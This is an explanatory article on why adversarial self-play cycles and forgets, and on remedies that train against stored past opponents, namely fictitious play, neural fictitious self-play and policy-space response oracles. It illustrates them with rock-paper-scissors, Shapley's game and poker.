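# Training against past opponents to suppress cycling and forgetting in adversarial self-play

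## Why self-play goes round in circles and forgets

In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against copies of itself. Arthur Samuel used self-play for checkers in 1959, IBM researchers used it for the backgammon program TD-Gammon in 1992, and it later produced AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go at a superhuman level. Self-play needs no human teacher, and the opponent gets stronger as the learner does.

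Self-play has two well-known defects: a program can keep returning to strategies it had abandoned, and it can lose the ability to beat opponents it once beat. One family of remedies is to save copies of earlier opponents and train against them as well as the current one. Researchers developed these remedies mostly on games, but the same defects can arise when two language models train against each other, for instance when one writes solutions and the other judges whether they are correct.

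### The game and its terms

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player follows a policy, a rule for choosing moves, which in modern programs is usually a neural network. Rock-paper-scissors is about the smallest game in which self-play can cycle and forget. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
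| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A policy can play the same move every time or randomise. A best response is a policy that scores as high as possible against a given opponent, so paper is the best response to rock. The opponent can also be a mixture, which is a set of policies with a probability for each. A player using a mixture draws one policy at the start of a game and follows it to the end. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies or mixtures, one for each player, where neither player can score higher by changing only their own. Rock-paper-scissors has only one, in which both players choose each move with probability one third.

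Exploitability measures how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium. Write u(a, b) for player 1's payoff when player 1 uses policy a and player 2 uses policy b. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define the exploitability of the pair as

½ × [ max u(a′, b) − min u(a, b′) ]

where the maximum runs over everything player 1 could do instead and the minimum over everything player 2 could do instead. This is what a worst-case opponent wins on average when it plays half its games in each seat. If both players always choose rock, paper beats either of them every time and the exploitability is 1, the highest value the table allows. If both choose rock half the time and each other move a quarter of the time, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, so the exploitability is 0.25. At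 one third each it is zero.

### Answering the latest move

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player always switches to the best response to its opponent's latest move, and the opponent is a copy that does the same. Both players switch from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, and the cycle repeats forever. Each new policy beats the previous one in every game, but each also has exploitability 1, so the player stays exactly as easy to beat as it was at the start.

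Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, trace this to self-play's assumption that a policy which beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. The assumption holds in a transitive game, which they define as one where every policy v has a rating f(v) and the result of v against w is f(v) − f(w). Chess ratings use a similar model, in which an S-shaped curve converts the difference in ratings into a probability of winning. Under that model, a learner training against a fixed weak opponent soon stops improving, because it wins nearly every game and small changes to its policy no longer alter the result. Self-play avoids this problem by supplying ever stronger opponents, which is a large part of why people use it.

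Rock-paper-scissors has no such ratings. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, call a game non-transitive if it contains three policies such that A beats B and B beats C, but A fails to beat C. Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game between parametrised policies is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. In a cyclic game, each policy's wins and losses cancel out over the whole space of opponents. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) also splits games into a transitive and a non-transitive component. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, say that most real-world games are strongly non-transitive.

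The risk of cycling depends partly on what the players can see. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, such as chess, but can oscillate in games such as poker, where players hold hidden cards. The proof covers only the end point, so a chess or Go program that stops short of perfect play may still cycle through imperfect policies along the way.

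Populations can cycle even when players are free to randomise their moves. In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) evolved two populations of 20 rock-paper-scissors players for 256 generations. Each player had three numbers summing to 100 that set its probabilities of choosing rock, paper and scissors, so mutation could always reach a near-perfect player (33, 33, 34). Selection favoured the players that scored best against the current opposing population. Both populations still cycled, with each cycle taking about 40 generations, because any lean towards paper in one population rewarded scissors in the other, which then rewarded rock in the first.

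Learners that update a policy in small gradient steps also cycle in such games. Rudolph and colleagues note that under plain self-play, the policies of these learners generally cycle, diverge or move chaotically instead of settling at a Nash equilibrium.

### Cycling and forgetting have different causes

The rock-paper-scissors loop can occur without any forgetting. A player who remembers that paper beats rock will still choose scissors when the opponent is playing paper. The loop comes from the payoffs and the rule of answering only the latest move. Better memory would not lead to a policy that beats all three moves, because none exists. If a policy plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, its average score is p − s against rock, s − r against paper and r − p against scissors. These scores always add up to zero, so raising the score against one move lowers it against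 at least one other.

Forgetting comes from the learner. A game might have two openings, A and B, each with a winning reply, and a single player could learn both replies without conflict. A network trains until it always beats an opponent that only plays A, then trains against one that only plays B. The updates for B change weights that the reply to A depended on, so the network may start losing to the first opponent again. The game doesn't force this loss, since both opponents are fixed scripts and one policy can beat both.

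*Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (2017) reports a roughly similar case in a family of attacker–defender games whose optimal play is known. A defender trained on a smaller version of the game and then on a larger one showed catastrophic forgetting, which means that a network loses an old skill while it learns a new one. The experimenters had changed the game themselves, so the forgetting can be explained without two players adapting to each other.

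Cycling and forgetting are separate failures that are easily confused. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement of its StarCraft II program, calls forgetting the most salient drawback of self-play and says it can create a cycle. Its example is rock, paper and scissors, where players can cycle without forgetting anything. In neural networks, though, forgetting can cause cycling. If a network loses its reply to opening A, its opponent profits by going back to A. The network then relearns that reply but forgets its reply to opening B, and the pair ends up in a loop that a learner with a better memory would have avoided.

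Playing the current policy against checkpoints saved during training shows whether it is cycling or forgetting. In the rock-paper-scissors loop, the sixth policy, scissors, beats the fifth, loses to the fourth, draws with the third, beats the second and loses to the first, so the results repeat every three policies. In the example with two openings, the score against the first opponent instead drops once and stays low, although a checkpoint from the middle of training still beats that opponent.

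A loop caused by forgetting is harder to diagnose, because its results also go up and down. It can help to train a new policy against all the old opponents at once. If it beats every one of them, a single policy could have kept the old wins, and the problem was the learner rather than the game. A failure is less informative, because the new policy may have trained badly. *DiffFP* (2025) points out that progress can stall even in transitive games, because of local minima or because the network cannot represent a better policy.

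Testing players against their opponents' ancestors goes back to 1995, when Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed it for simulated pursuers and evaders. They expected a plot of the results to show a smooth gradient if the players progressed steadily, and diagonal bands if they cycled. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 such plots in the literature. Eight showed progress, four showed no progress, ten had an irregular tartan pattern, and none had regular bands. In their own simulations, either irregular cycling or random drift could produce the tartan pattern, so it is weak evidence for either.

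Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, applied the same kind of test to a neural network. They used PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, to train it on ten-round matches of rock-paper-scissors in which players remember the last three rounds. They saved 100 checkpoints over 12,800 matches and played them all against each other. The table of results is called a meta-game when it is treated as a game whose moves are the stored policies. Under plain self-play, almost every checkpoint alternated between winning and losing as the opponent's age changed. The table comes from a single training run, which Hernandez and colleagues describe as representative of many.

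Checkpoints can also miss strategies because they all come from the same training run. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is the stronger policy, and Balduzzi and colleagues warn that any policy that looks dominated may belong to a loop that is still partly unseen. *BRExIt* (2022) reports an example from the board game Connect4, in which a learner was frozen after 200,000, 400,000 and 600,000 games. The earliest copy was the weakest of the three when they played one another but the strongest against an outside tree-search program.

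### Keeping old opponents

The remedies all keep old opponents and train against a probability distribution over them. This reduces forgetting because the player keeps practising the skills that beat those opponents. It also slows cycling. Suppose the player has met rock and then paper. The best response to paper alone is scissors. Against an equal mixture of rock and paper, however, scissors wins one game and loses the next for an average of zero, while paper beats rock and draws with paper for an average of 0.5. The player therefore stays with paper. Fictitious play, the oldest of these methods, repeatedly chooses a best response to the average of everything the opponent has done so far.

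Designing a method that trains against past opponents means deciding which policies to store, how to sample opponents from them, and which policy or mixture to keep at the end. Hernandez and colleagues formalize the first two decisions with a pool of policies called a "menagerie", a curator that adds and removes policies, and a sampling distribution that picks opponents. Most known methods fit this scheme. Plain self-play is the extreme case where the pool holds only the latest policy.

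At the other extreme, *BRExIt* added a copy of the learner to the pool after every game of Connect4, and credits this with preventing both forgetting and cycling, at least in relatively simple games. A large pool takes up disk space, but running matches is the bigger burden for any method that needs to know how the stored policies fare against each other. The number of pairings grows with the square of the pool size. At the 30 matches per pairing that Hernandez and colleagues used, 100 policies require roughly 150,000 matches.

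In their experiment, when the learner met opponents drawn uniformly from its whole history, most checkpoints beat most of their predecessors and the cycling disappeared. When it met only opponents from the more recent half, it tended to beat the policies in that half and lose to those just outside it. However, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) observes that a uniform draw can use many games on opponents far weaker than the learner, from which it learns little. If the pool grows during training, a uniform draw also favours the oldest policies over the whole run, because they have been available the longest. Hernandez and colleagues tried to correct that bias by favouring newer policies, but the cycling came back. Other systems, including the StarCraft league, weight the draw by how often the learner beats each opponent.

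In rock-paper-scissors, how exploitable the result of self-play is depends on which policies are kept at the end. The last policy in the loop is a single move, with exploitability 1, while an equal mixture of the last three policies is the Nash equilibrium, with exploitability 0. Hernandez and colleagues saw a similar effect when they compared methods using the best mixture of each method's checkpoints. The gaps between methods shrank towards zero as training went on, and plain self-play, whose individual checkpoints had cycled badly, came out ahead of the full-history method. They suggest this is probably because self-play had passed through rock, paper and scissors early, and almost any policy for the game can be made by mixing those three.

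Rudolph and colleagues stress that the theoretical convergence guarantees of fictitious play and the related double oracle method also apply to an average or mixture of the policies found during training, not to the last one. A developer who wants to deploy a single network still has to extract one from the mixture.

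## Fictitious play: answering the average of past opponents

George Brown published fictitious play in 1951 as a way to solve zero-sum games. The game is played repeatedly, and each player answers the opponent's average play so far. The name comes from Brown's idea of a player simulating the game in their head.

Take a payoff table in which player 1 picks a row, player 2 picks a column, and player 2 pays player 1 the number where they meet. After t rounds, let x be the share of rounds in which player 1 chose each row, and y the share in which player 2 chose each column. In the next round player 1 picks the row i that scores highest against y, and player 2 picks the column j that costs least against x. The shares then become

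x(t+1) = t/(t+1) × x(t) + 1/(t+1) × e(i)

y(t+1) = t/(t+1) × y(t) + 1/(t+1) × e(j)

where e(i) means playing row i every time. The opening moves are arbitrary. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, describe this as a step from the old average towards the newest best response, with a step size of 1/(t+1). With a step size of 1, the old average would drop out and the players would answer only the latest move, which is the rule that loops forever in rock-paper-scissors.

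### Rock-paper-scissors, round by round

Suppose both players open with rock and keep their current move when it ties for best. Their histories are identical, so they always make the same move. After r rocks, p papers and s scissors, rock scores s − p against that history, paper scores r − s and scissors scores p − r.

After the first round the counts are (1, 0, 0), so both players switch to paper. Two rounds later the counts are (1, 2, 0), and paper and scissors tie with a score of 1 each. The players stay with paper for one more round, which puts scissors ahead by 2 to 1, and then both switch to scissors.

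| Run | Move | Rounds in the run | Rounds so far | Counts (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability of the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Rock | 1 | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 2 | Paper | 3 | 4 | (1, 3, 0) | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | Scissors | 6 | 10 | (1, 3, 6) | 3/10 = 0.30 |
| 4 | Rock | 9 | 19 | (10, 3, 6) | 4/19 = 0.21 |
| 5 | Paper | 12 | 31 | (10, 15, 6) | 5/31 = 0.16 |

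An opponent's best single move against the first 31 rounds is scissors, which would beat the 15 papers and lose to the 10 rocks, for an average gain of 5/31, or about 0.16 a round.

The pattern continues, with each run three rounds longer than the one before. After n runs, the players have played 1 + 3n(n − 1)/2 rounds, and the best response to the whole history gains n in total. Exploitability is this gain divided by the number of rounds, which is about 0.82/√t after t rounds. Halving it therefore takes about four times as many rounds, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 6,700 rounds.

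The players never stop cycling. In the hundredth run they make the same move 297 times in a row, and an opponent who knew that move would win every round. Only their average play gets harder to beat, because each new run is a smaller share of the history.

The tie rule changes the details but not the pattern. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives the sequence for players who break ties by choosing the move listed first. Their runs last 1, 3, 5, 7 rounds and so on, and the error again shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

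### What Robinson proved

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the exploitability of the players' average strategies goes to zero in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of moves. This holds for any opening moves and any way of breaking ties.

The averages also may not converge to a single equilibrium. Some games have many equilibria, and *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) gives examples where the averages approach the set of equilibria but never converge to any point in it, whichever best responses the players choose. This matters little if the goal is a policy that is hard to beat, since the exploitability still goes to zero.

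Robinson's theorem assumes that each player finds an exact best response, which a neural network rarely does. Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, rely on a looser version that Leslie and Collins published in 2006. It allows approximate best responses as long as their shortfall shrinks to zero. It also allows step sizes other than 1/(t+1), as long as they shrink to zero slowly enough that their sum grows without limit.

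A constant step size fails that condition. It makes old opponents fade exponentially from the average, much as they disappear from a pool that keeps only recent checkpoints. The theorem therefore doesn't cover such a pool, although the pool may still work well in practice.

### How fast the average improves

Robinson didn't state a rate, but her proof, which removes one row or column of the table at a time, implies one. Daskalakis and Pan (2014) note in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* that the proof bounds the error by a multiple of t^(−1/(m+n−2)) for a table with m rows and n columns. For a ten-by-ten table, that is t^(−1/18), so halving the bound takes 2^18 (about 262,000) times as many rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the actual rate was t^(−1/2) in every game, as it is in rock-paper-scissors.

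Two variants of fictitious play gave good reason to believe him. One adds random noise to the scores before picking the best move, and it achieves that rate. The other runs in continuous time, so the averages move smoothly instead of in steps, and it is even faster, with an error proportional to 1/t. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019) explains why ordinary fictitious play is harder to analyse. The usual proofs require each player to do nearly as well over time as the best single move in hindsight, which fictitious play doesn't always do.

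Daskalakis and Pan found a counterexample to Karlin's conjecture in a simple game. Each player picks a number from 1 to n, and player 1 wins a point if the numbers match. Best responses are often tied, and the conjecture was supposed to hold however the players broke ties, so Daskalakis and Pan chose tie-breaks that would slow convergence. In the three-number game, these choices produced long stretches of play that used only two of the numbers, and play within each stretch followed a slow sequence from the two-number game. Repeating the construction for larger n gives a convergence rate of t^(−1/n).

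This result depended on adversarial tie-breaking. In preliminary simulations with random tie-breaking, Daskalakis and Pan saw convergence at about the rate Karlin conjectured. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* proved that rate for the matching game when each player breaks ties in a fixed order, and *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) proved it for generalised versions of rock-paper-scissors when both players start the same way. This left open a weaker conjecture that required players to break ties consistently.

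Wang disproved that version too, with a ten-by-ten game that has no ties after the first round. The game contains three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors and an opening move that the players never repeat. Play stays in one copy for a long stretch and then moves to the next. While play is in one copy, the payoffs that link the copies cancel the progress made in the others, so returning to a copy is almost like starting again. The error shrinks only as t^(−1/3).

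Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, show that convergence can be slower still. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 moves per player in which the error shrinks as t^(−1/k), again without ties after the first round. With 76 moves per player, the error shrinks as t^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds. Therefore, no single power of t bounds the error in every zero-sum game. They checked the construction in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They leave open which kinds of game guarantee Karlin's rate.

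All of these slow games are deliberate constructions, and Daskalakis and Pan's simulations suggested much faster convergence on random payoff tables. But even convergence at Karlin's rate takes a lot of computation when a neural network has to learn each best response, because each iteration then means solving a whole reinforcement learning problem, as Rudolph and colleagues point out. The 6,700 rounds of rock-paper-scissors would become 6,700 training runs. All three moves have appeared by round five, so most of those runs would go into getting their proportions right.

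### Attempts to speed it up

In rock-paper-scissors, much of the delay comes from players repeating a move long after its share has passed one third. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (Cloud, Wang and Kerr, 2023) reduces this overshooting by adding a step of lookahead. Each player first computes the opponent's best response to the player's own average and provisionally adds it to the opponent's history. The player then plays the best response to that extended history, and only this second response enters the permanent record.

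The anticipatory players start from rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. They play rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, rock, so their average strategy after six rounds is exactly one third on each action. Each player computes ten best responses in those rounds. After ten computations per player with the same tie rule, ordinary fictitious play has counts of (3, 3, 5) and an exploitability of 2/11, or about 0.18.

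Cloud and colleagues prove that in rock-paper-scissors the error of anticipatory fictitious play shrinks as 1/t, no matter how the players break ties. They also compared it with ordinary fictitious play on 1,000 random games with 30 moves per player, allowing each method the same number of best responses. Ordinary fictitious play was often ahead at the start, but by 130 best responses the anticipatory version was ahead in essentially every game. But its proven worst-case bound is the same as Robinson's, so the theory doesn't rule out games where it is very slow.

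Markakis and Santorinaios instead choose the step size that reduces exploitability the most at each iteration. This can stall in rock-paper-scissors, because the best step after a tie may be zero. Their first trial kept going only because of rounding errors, so they required a small minimum step. With this minimum, they prove that the error shrinks as 1/t, multiplied by a constant that depends on the game. Finding the best step requires measuring exploitability at many candidate averages. This takes little compute with a payoff table, but in a large game each measurement could need new best responses.

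### Shapley's game: when the averages cycle too

Robinson's theorem applies only when one player's gain is the other's loss. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes how Lloyd Shapley used a variation on rock-paper-scissors in 1964 to show what can happen in other games. In one version, the row player chooses a, b or c and the column player chooses A, B or C. If they choose the same letter, neither scores. The table gives the scores for the other six pairs of moves and which player could do better by switching.

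| Moves | Row player's score | Column player's score | Better switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a, B) | 2 | 1 | Column player to C |
| (a, C) | 1 | 2 | Row player to b |
| (b, C) | 2 | 1 | Column player to A |
| (b, A) | 1 | 2 | Row player to c |
| (c, A) | 2 | 1 | Column player to B |
| (c, B) | 1 | 2 | Row player to a |

At equilibrium, both players choose each move a third of the time. But if they start at (a, B), each switch leads to the pair in the next row, and the last leads back to (a, B).

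If the players keep their current actions when tied, they play the first six pairs of actions for 1, 3, 9, 24, 63 and 162 rounds. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, each run is three rounds longer than the last, so a single run eventually hardly moves the average. Here each run is roughly two and a half times as long as the last and by its end makes up more than half of the history, so the averages keep swinging. After 37 rounds, the row player has chosen b 89% of the time. After 262 rounds, its most frequent action is c, at 86%, and after 1,732 rounds it is a, at 85%.

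Both players also earn more by cycling than they would at equilibrium. They never choose the same letter, so they share three points every round and average 1.5 each. At equilibrium, their letters would match a third of the time and they would average 1 each.

Fictitious play does converge in some other games that are not zero-sum, including potential games, in which a single function tracks every player's gain from changing moves. But it is not guaranteed to converge in all of them. So if two language models train against each other with rewards that partly coincide, training each on the other's full history may not stop the cycling, even with perfect best responses.

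### From payoff tables to poker

A payoff table has a row for every complete plan a player could follow. In poker, a plan has to cover every combination of cards and bets the player might face, so the number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the game. Heinrich and colleagues avoided the table by using policies that give a probability for each action at each decision. Each iteration of XFP, their exact version of fictitious play, takes time proportional to the number of game states.

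Averaging such policies is less simple than it looks. Imagine two stored policies, each used in half of all games. The first reaches a certain decision in 10% of its games and always bluffs there. The second reaches it in 90% of its games and never bluffs. A player who uses this mixture bluffs in only a tenth of the games that reach the decision, although the plain average of the two bluffing rates is a half. The correct average weights each policy by how often its own choices lead to the decision:

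probability of action a at decision s ∝ w₁ × reach₁(s) × π₁(s, a) + w₂ × reach₂(s) × π₂(s, a)

w₁ and w₂ are the weights in the mixture, and π₁ and π₂ are the two policies. Heinrich and colleagues compared XFP with the unweighted version in Leduc Hold'em, a small poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. In five runs of 400,000 iterations each, the unweighted version gave noisy results, while XFP reliably got much closer to equilibrium.

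XFP still has to visit every state of the game, so Heinrich and colleagues introduced fictitious self-play for larger games, which learns from sampled games. Reinforcement learning finds an approximate best response to the opponent's average policy. Supervised learning, which trains a model to reproduce examples, then builds the player's own average policy from records of its past behaviour.

The learner doesn't have to start from scratch at each iteration, because the opponent's average changes little from one to the next. If a policy scores within ε of the best score against the old average, and the step size is α, then it scores within ε + α(R − ε) of the best score against the new one, where R is the range of payoffs. At iteration 100, with payoffs from −1 to 1, a previously perfect response would be at most 0.02 short of the best score. As of 2015, it was still not known whether a fixed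 amount of learning per iteration is enough to guarantee convergence.

Sampling paid off as the games grew. With 300 seconds of training, XFP clearly won in six-card Leduc, but it learned more slowly than fictitious self-play when the deck had 60 cards. The other test was the last betting round of Texas Hold'em, with an expert's estimate of which cards each player was likely to hold. There, fictitious self-play reached an exploitability of 0.055 in 30 seconds, while XFP was still above 0.13 after 300 seconds. (Heinrich and colleagues report twice these values, because they add the two players' losses instead of averaging them.)

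### Neural fictitious self-play

Heinrich and Silver (2016) adapted fictitious play to neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*. In their method, neural fictitious self-play, each player has two networks and two memories.

The first network learns a best response by estimating the expected payoff of each action. It picks the action with the highest estimate, apart from some random exploration. It trains on a memory of recent play against the opponent, in which new records overwrite the oldest.

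The second network learns the player's average policy. It trains by imitation on a separate memory of situations and the actions that the best-response network chose in them. This fixed-size memory must represent the whole history equally, so Heinrich and Silver fill it by reservoir sampling. Once the memory is full, the nth record enters with probability equal to the memory's capacity divided by n, and replaces a random existing one. Every record seen so far is therefore equally likely to be in the memory. After twenty million records, a memory with room for two million would hold a random tenth of them, from all stages of training.

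Heinrich and Silver have each player randomly choose a network at the start of every game, using the best response with probability 0.1 and the average otherwise. Only games played with the best-response network add to the imitation memory, so players that always used the average network would produce no examples of best-response play for it to learn from. If they always used the best-response network, each would be training against the opponent's latest policy again.

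In Leduc Hold'em the average policy reached an exploitability of 0.06, which XFP needs about 1,000 iterations to match. Larger networks did better. Replacing the reservoir with a sliding window of recent behaviour made training diverge, which fits the theory's requirement that old policies keep their weight. Raising the mixing probability from 0.1 to 0.5 stalled progress.

Heinrich and Silver also tried averaging without changing the opponents. They trained DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method, in ordinary self-play while a second network passively learned its average behaviour. Neither the current policy nor the average approached equilibrium. This suggests that players have to face the average during training, although the comparison covers only one small game. Heinrich and Silver think one reason for the failure is that DQN's training data came from a narrow range of situations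 that shifted abruptly, whereas the average policy changes slowly.

Their larger test was Limit Texas Hold'em, a full-scale poker game with fixed bet sizes. The trained program played the top three entrants in a 2014 computer poker competition and lost to all three, by 52.1 thousandths of a big blind (the larger compulsory bet) per hand against escabeche, 17.4 against SmooCT and 13.6 against Hyperborean. A player who folds every hand loses 750, and expert humans typically win 40 to 60 in high-stakes online games, so these were fairly close matches for a program that had learned without expert knowledge of poker.

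The policy in those matches always took the average network's most likely action. In tests against SmooCT during training, this policy lost about 20 per hand, while the average policy lost about 50. Always taking the most likely action removes the randomness that makes an equilibrium policy hard to exploit. Results against three fixed programs also don't measure how much a best response would win. Neural fictitious self-play was an important early result, but it did not outperform well-tuned ordinary policy-gradient methods in later tests by Rudolph and colleagues.

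### What it costs to keep an average policy

Averaging the weights of all the stored networks into a single network doesn't generally average their strategies, because a network's output isn't a linear function of its weights. Suppose a network has one adjustable number w and bluffs with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). One checkpoint has w = 0 and bluffs half the time, and another has w = 6 and bluffs 99.8% of the time. An equal mixture of the two bluffs about 75% of the time, but a network with the average weight, w = 3, bluffs 95% of the time.

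Averaging weights can work much worse when the network has hidden units. A small network can compute f(x) = x with two hidden units, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. Swapping the units reorders the weights without changing the function. If the input and output weights are both 1 for one unit and both −1 for the other, averaging the original network with the swapped copy sets every weight to zero, so the averaged network always outputs zero. Checkpoints from a single run usually line up better than this, but averaging their weights is still not guaranteed to produce the average policy.

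The exact alternative is to store every policy and draw one at random for each game. Only one network has to run per move, but the storage grows with every iteration. A language model with seven billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a thousand of them would fill 14 terabytes. Training against the mixture may also require more memory, because games running in parallel may each need a different network loaded.

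The opponent also must not know which policy was drawn. In rock-paper-scissors each stored policy plays a single move, so an opponent who knew the policy would win every time. The guarantee applies when the player draws again for each game. A player who kept the same policy for many games would gradually reveal it.

A single network can also learn to imitate the mixture, a process called distillation, as the second network does in neural fictitious self-play. Heinrich and colleagues cite Harold Kuhn's 1953 theorem, which implies that a suitable single policy always exists if players remember everything they have seen and done. In practice the network only approximates that policy. Imitation also requires a large, representative record of past play. For Limit Texas Hold'em, Heinrich and Silver stored up to 30 million entries.

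## Policy-space response oracles: solving a game among stored policies

Fictitious play can increase a move's weight only by playing it again, so its mixture is slow to reach the right proportions. The double oracle algorithm stores each policy once and calculates the proportions directly.

McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003), developed the algorithm for planning problems, such as a robot crossing an area where an adversary places sensors. The robot's possible routes are the rows of a zero-sum payoff table, and the adversary's possible sensor placements are the columns. The full table may be far too large to write out, but ordinary planning algorithms can quickly find the best route for any one placement. An oracle is a routine that returns a best response, and this algorithm uses one for each player.

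Each player starts with a small pool, often a single policy. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Fill in the meta-game table with the average result of each stored policy against each of the opponent's stored policies.
2. Solve the table for a Nash equilibrium, which gives each player a mixture over their own pool.
3. Find each player's best response to the opponent's mixture, searching the whole game and not only the pool.
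4. Add the best responses to the pools, and go back to step 1.

The algorithm stops when neither player's best response improves on the current mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, both players' pools might start with only rock. The game is symmetric, so the two pools stay identical to each other.

| Pool | Equilibrium of the meta-game | Best response | Exploitability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
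| Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing scores above 0 | 0 |

Adding two policies to the pool solves the game exactly. In the second row, rock has no weight in the mixture because paper beats it. But rock stays in the pool and gets its weight back as soon as scissors is added. A player that had discarded rock would have to learn it again.

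A similar idea appeared in biologically inspired computing in the same year. Researchers who evolved competing populations had trouble with cycles and with traits that disappeared and later became useful again, according to the survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Ficici and Pollack's "Nash memory" (2003) kept an archive of strategies and looked for an equilibrium among them.

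When double oracle stops, neither player can gain by changing policy, so the final mixtures are a Nash equilibrium of the full game. It always stops in a finite game because each iteration adds at least one new policy, but in the worst case it has to add every policy in the game first.

### Choosing the mixture to train against

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) extended double oracle to games that need neural networks, in a method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). PSRO uses reinforcement learning to find an approximate best response in step 3 and simulates games to fill in the table. The opponent's mixture stays fixed while the new policy trains, so the learner faces an ordinary single-player problem.

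They also allowed step 2 to use any rule that turns the table into a mixture, instead of only the equilibrium, and called this rule the meta-solver. Three choices of meta-solver recover methods that predate PSRO. The last column lists the policies that each choice would add in rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock, if a player keeps its current move in a tie.

| Meta-solver | Resulting method | Policies added |
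| --- | --- | --- |
| All weight on the newest policy | Self-play against the latest opponent | Paper, scissors, rock, paper, and so on forever |
| Equal weight on every policy | Fictitious play | Paper three times, then scissors six times, and so on |
| Nash equilibrium of the table | Double oracle | Paper, scissors, then stop |

The equilibrium is the most common choice, but it can assign zero probability to most of the pool. In the second iteration of rock-paper-scissors, the learner practises only against paper and learns a policy that loses to rock. Bighashdel and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the equilibrium of a table that is still missing most of the game. Lanctot and colleagues proposed projected replicator dynamics, a meta-solver that gives every stored policy at least a minimum probability. Other methods mix the equilibrium with a uniform distribution or stop the equilibrium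 calculation early.

### What each new policy costs

Adding each policy requires a reinforcement learning run. The stopping rule also becomes less reliable, because a run that finds no improvement may have trained badly. Bighashdel and colleagues note that PSRO with the equilibrium meta-solver keeps double oracle's guarantee as long as each run has some chance of finding an improvement when one exists.

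Starting each new policy from an old one can shorten the runs, but Lian (2024), in *Fusion-PSRO*, argues that this limits exploration because the new policy starts with the old one's behavior. Fusion-PSRO instead starts from the averaged weights of several policies that have high probability in the equilibrium. Averaging weights does not average strategies, but the result is only a starting point for further training. Lian reports lower exploitability for nearly all the PSRO variants tested, in small matrix games, Leduc Hold'em and the bluffing game Liar's Dice.

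The table also grows. With two players, adding one policy to each pool of k policies creates 2k + 1 new entries, and the games played to fill them do not train any policy. With more players, the table needs an entry for every combination of their policies.

Each entry is also an estimate. If two policies are evenly matched and each game is scored 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the average of 1,000 games has a standard error of about 0.03, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 10,000 games. A small error in an entry can cause a large error in the equilibrium. If a pool holds two equally strong policies and the first averages 0.01 against the second by chance, the equilibrium puts all the weight on the first, so the next learner never trains against the second.

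Researchers are still trying to make the method more efficient. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) addresses the amount of data used in training, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) addresses the games played to fill in the payoff table.

### Games where the pool has to grow enormous

Double oracle often stops long before it has added every policy, but this is not guaranteed. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that it can need exponentially many iterations, both in games written as a tree of moves and in games that pass through a series of states the players only partly observe.

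Their construction is based on a game where each player picks a number and the bigger number wins. Twenty yes-or-no choices are enough to pick any number from 0 to 1,048,575, so a game with a short description can have over a million policies. Suppose both pools start with only 0. Every other number beats 0, so they are all best responses. If the oracle returns 1, the equilibrium of the table moves to 1, and every number from 2 upwards is then a best response. An oracle that always returns the smallest winning number will add all 1,048,575 remaining numbers one at a time, while one that returns the largest will finish after one addition.

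Zhang and Sandholm's results depend on which equilibrium or best response the algorithm picks when several are tied. But double oracle can be slow even without ties. Suppose the higher number wins, and winning by exactly one scores 2 points while any other win scores 1. The next number up is then the only best response at each step, so double oracle has to add every number in order.

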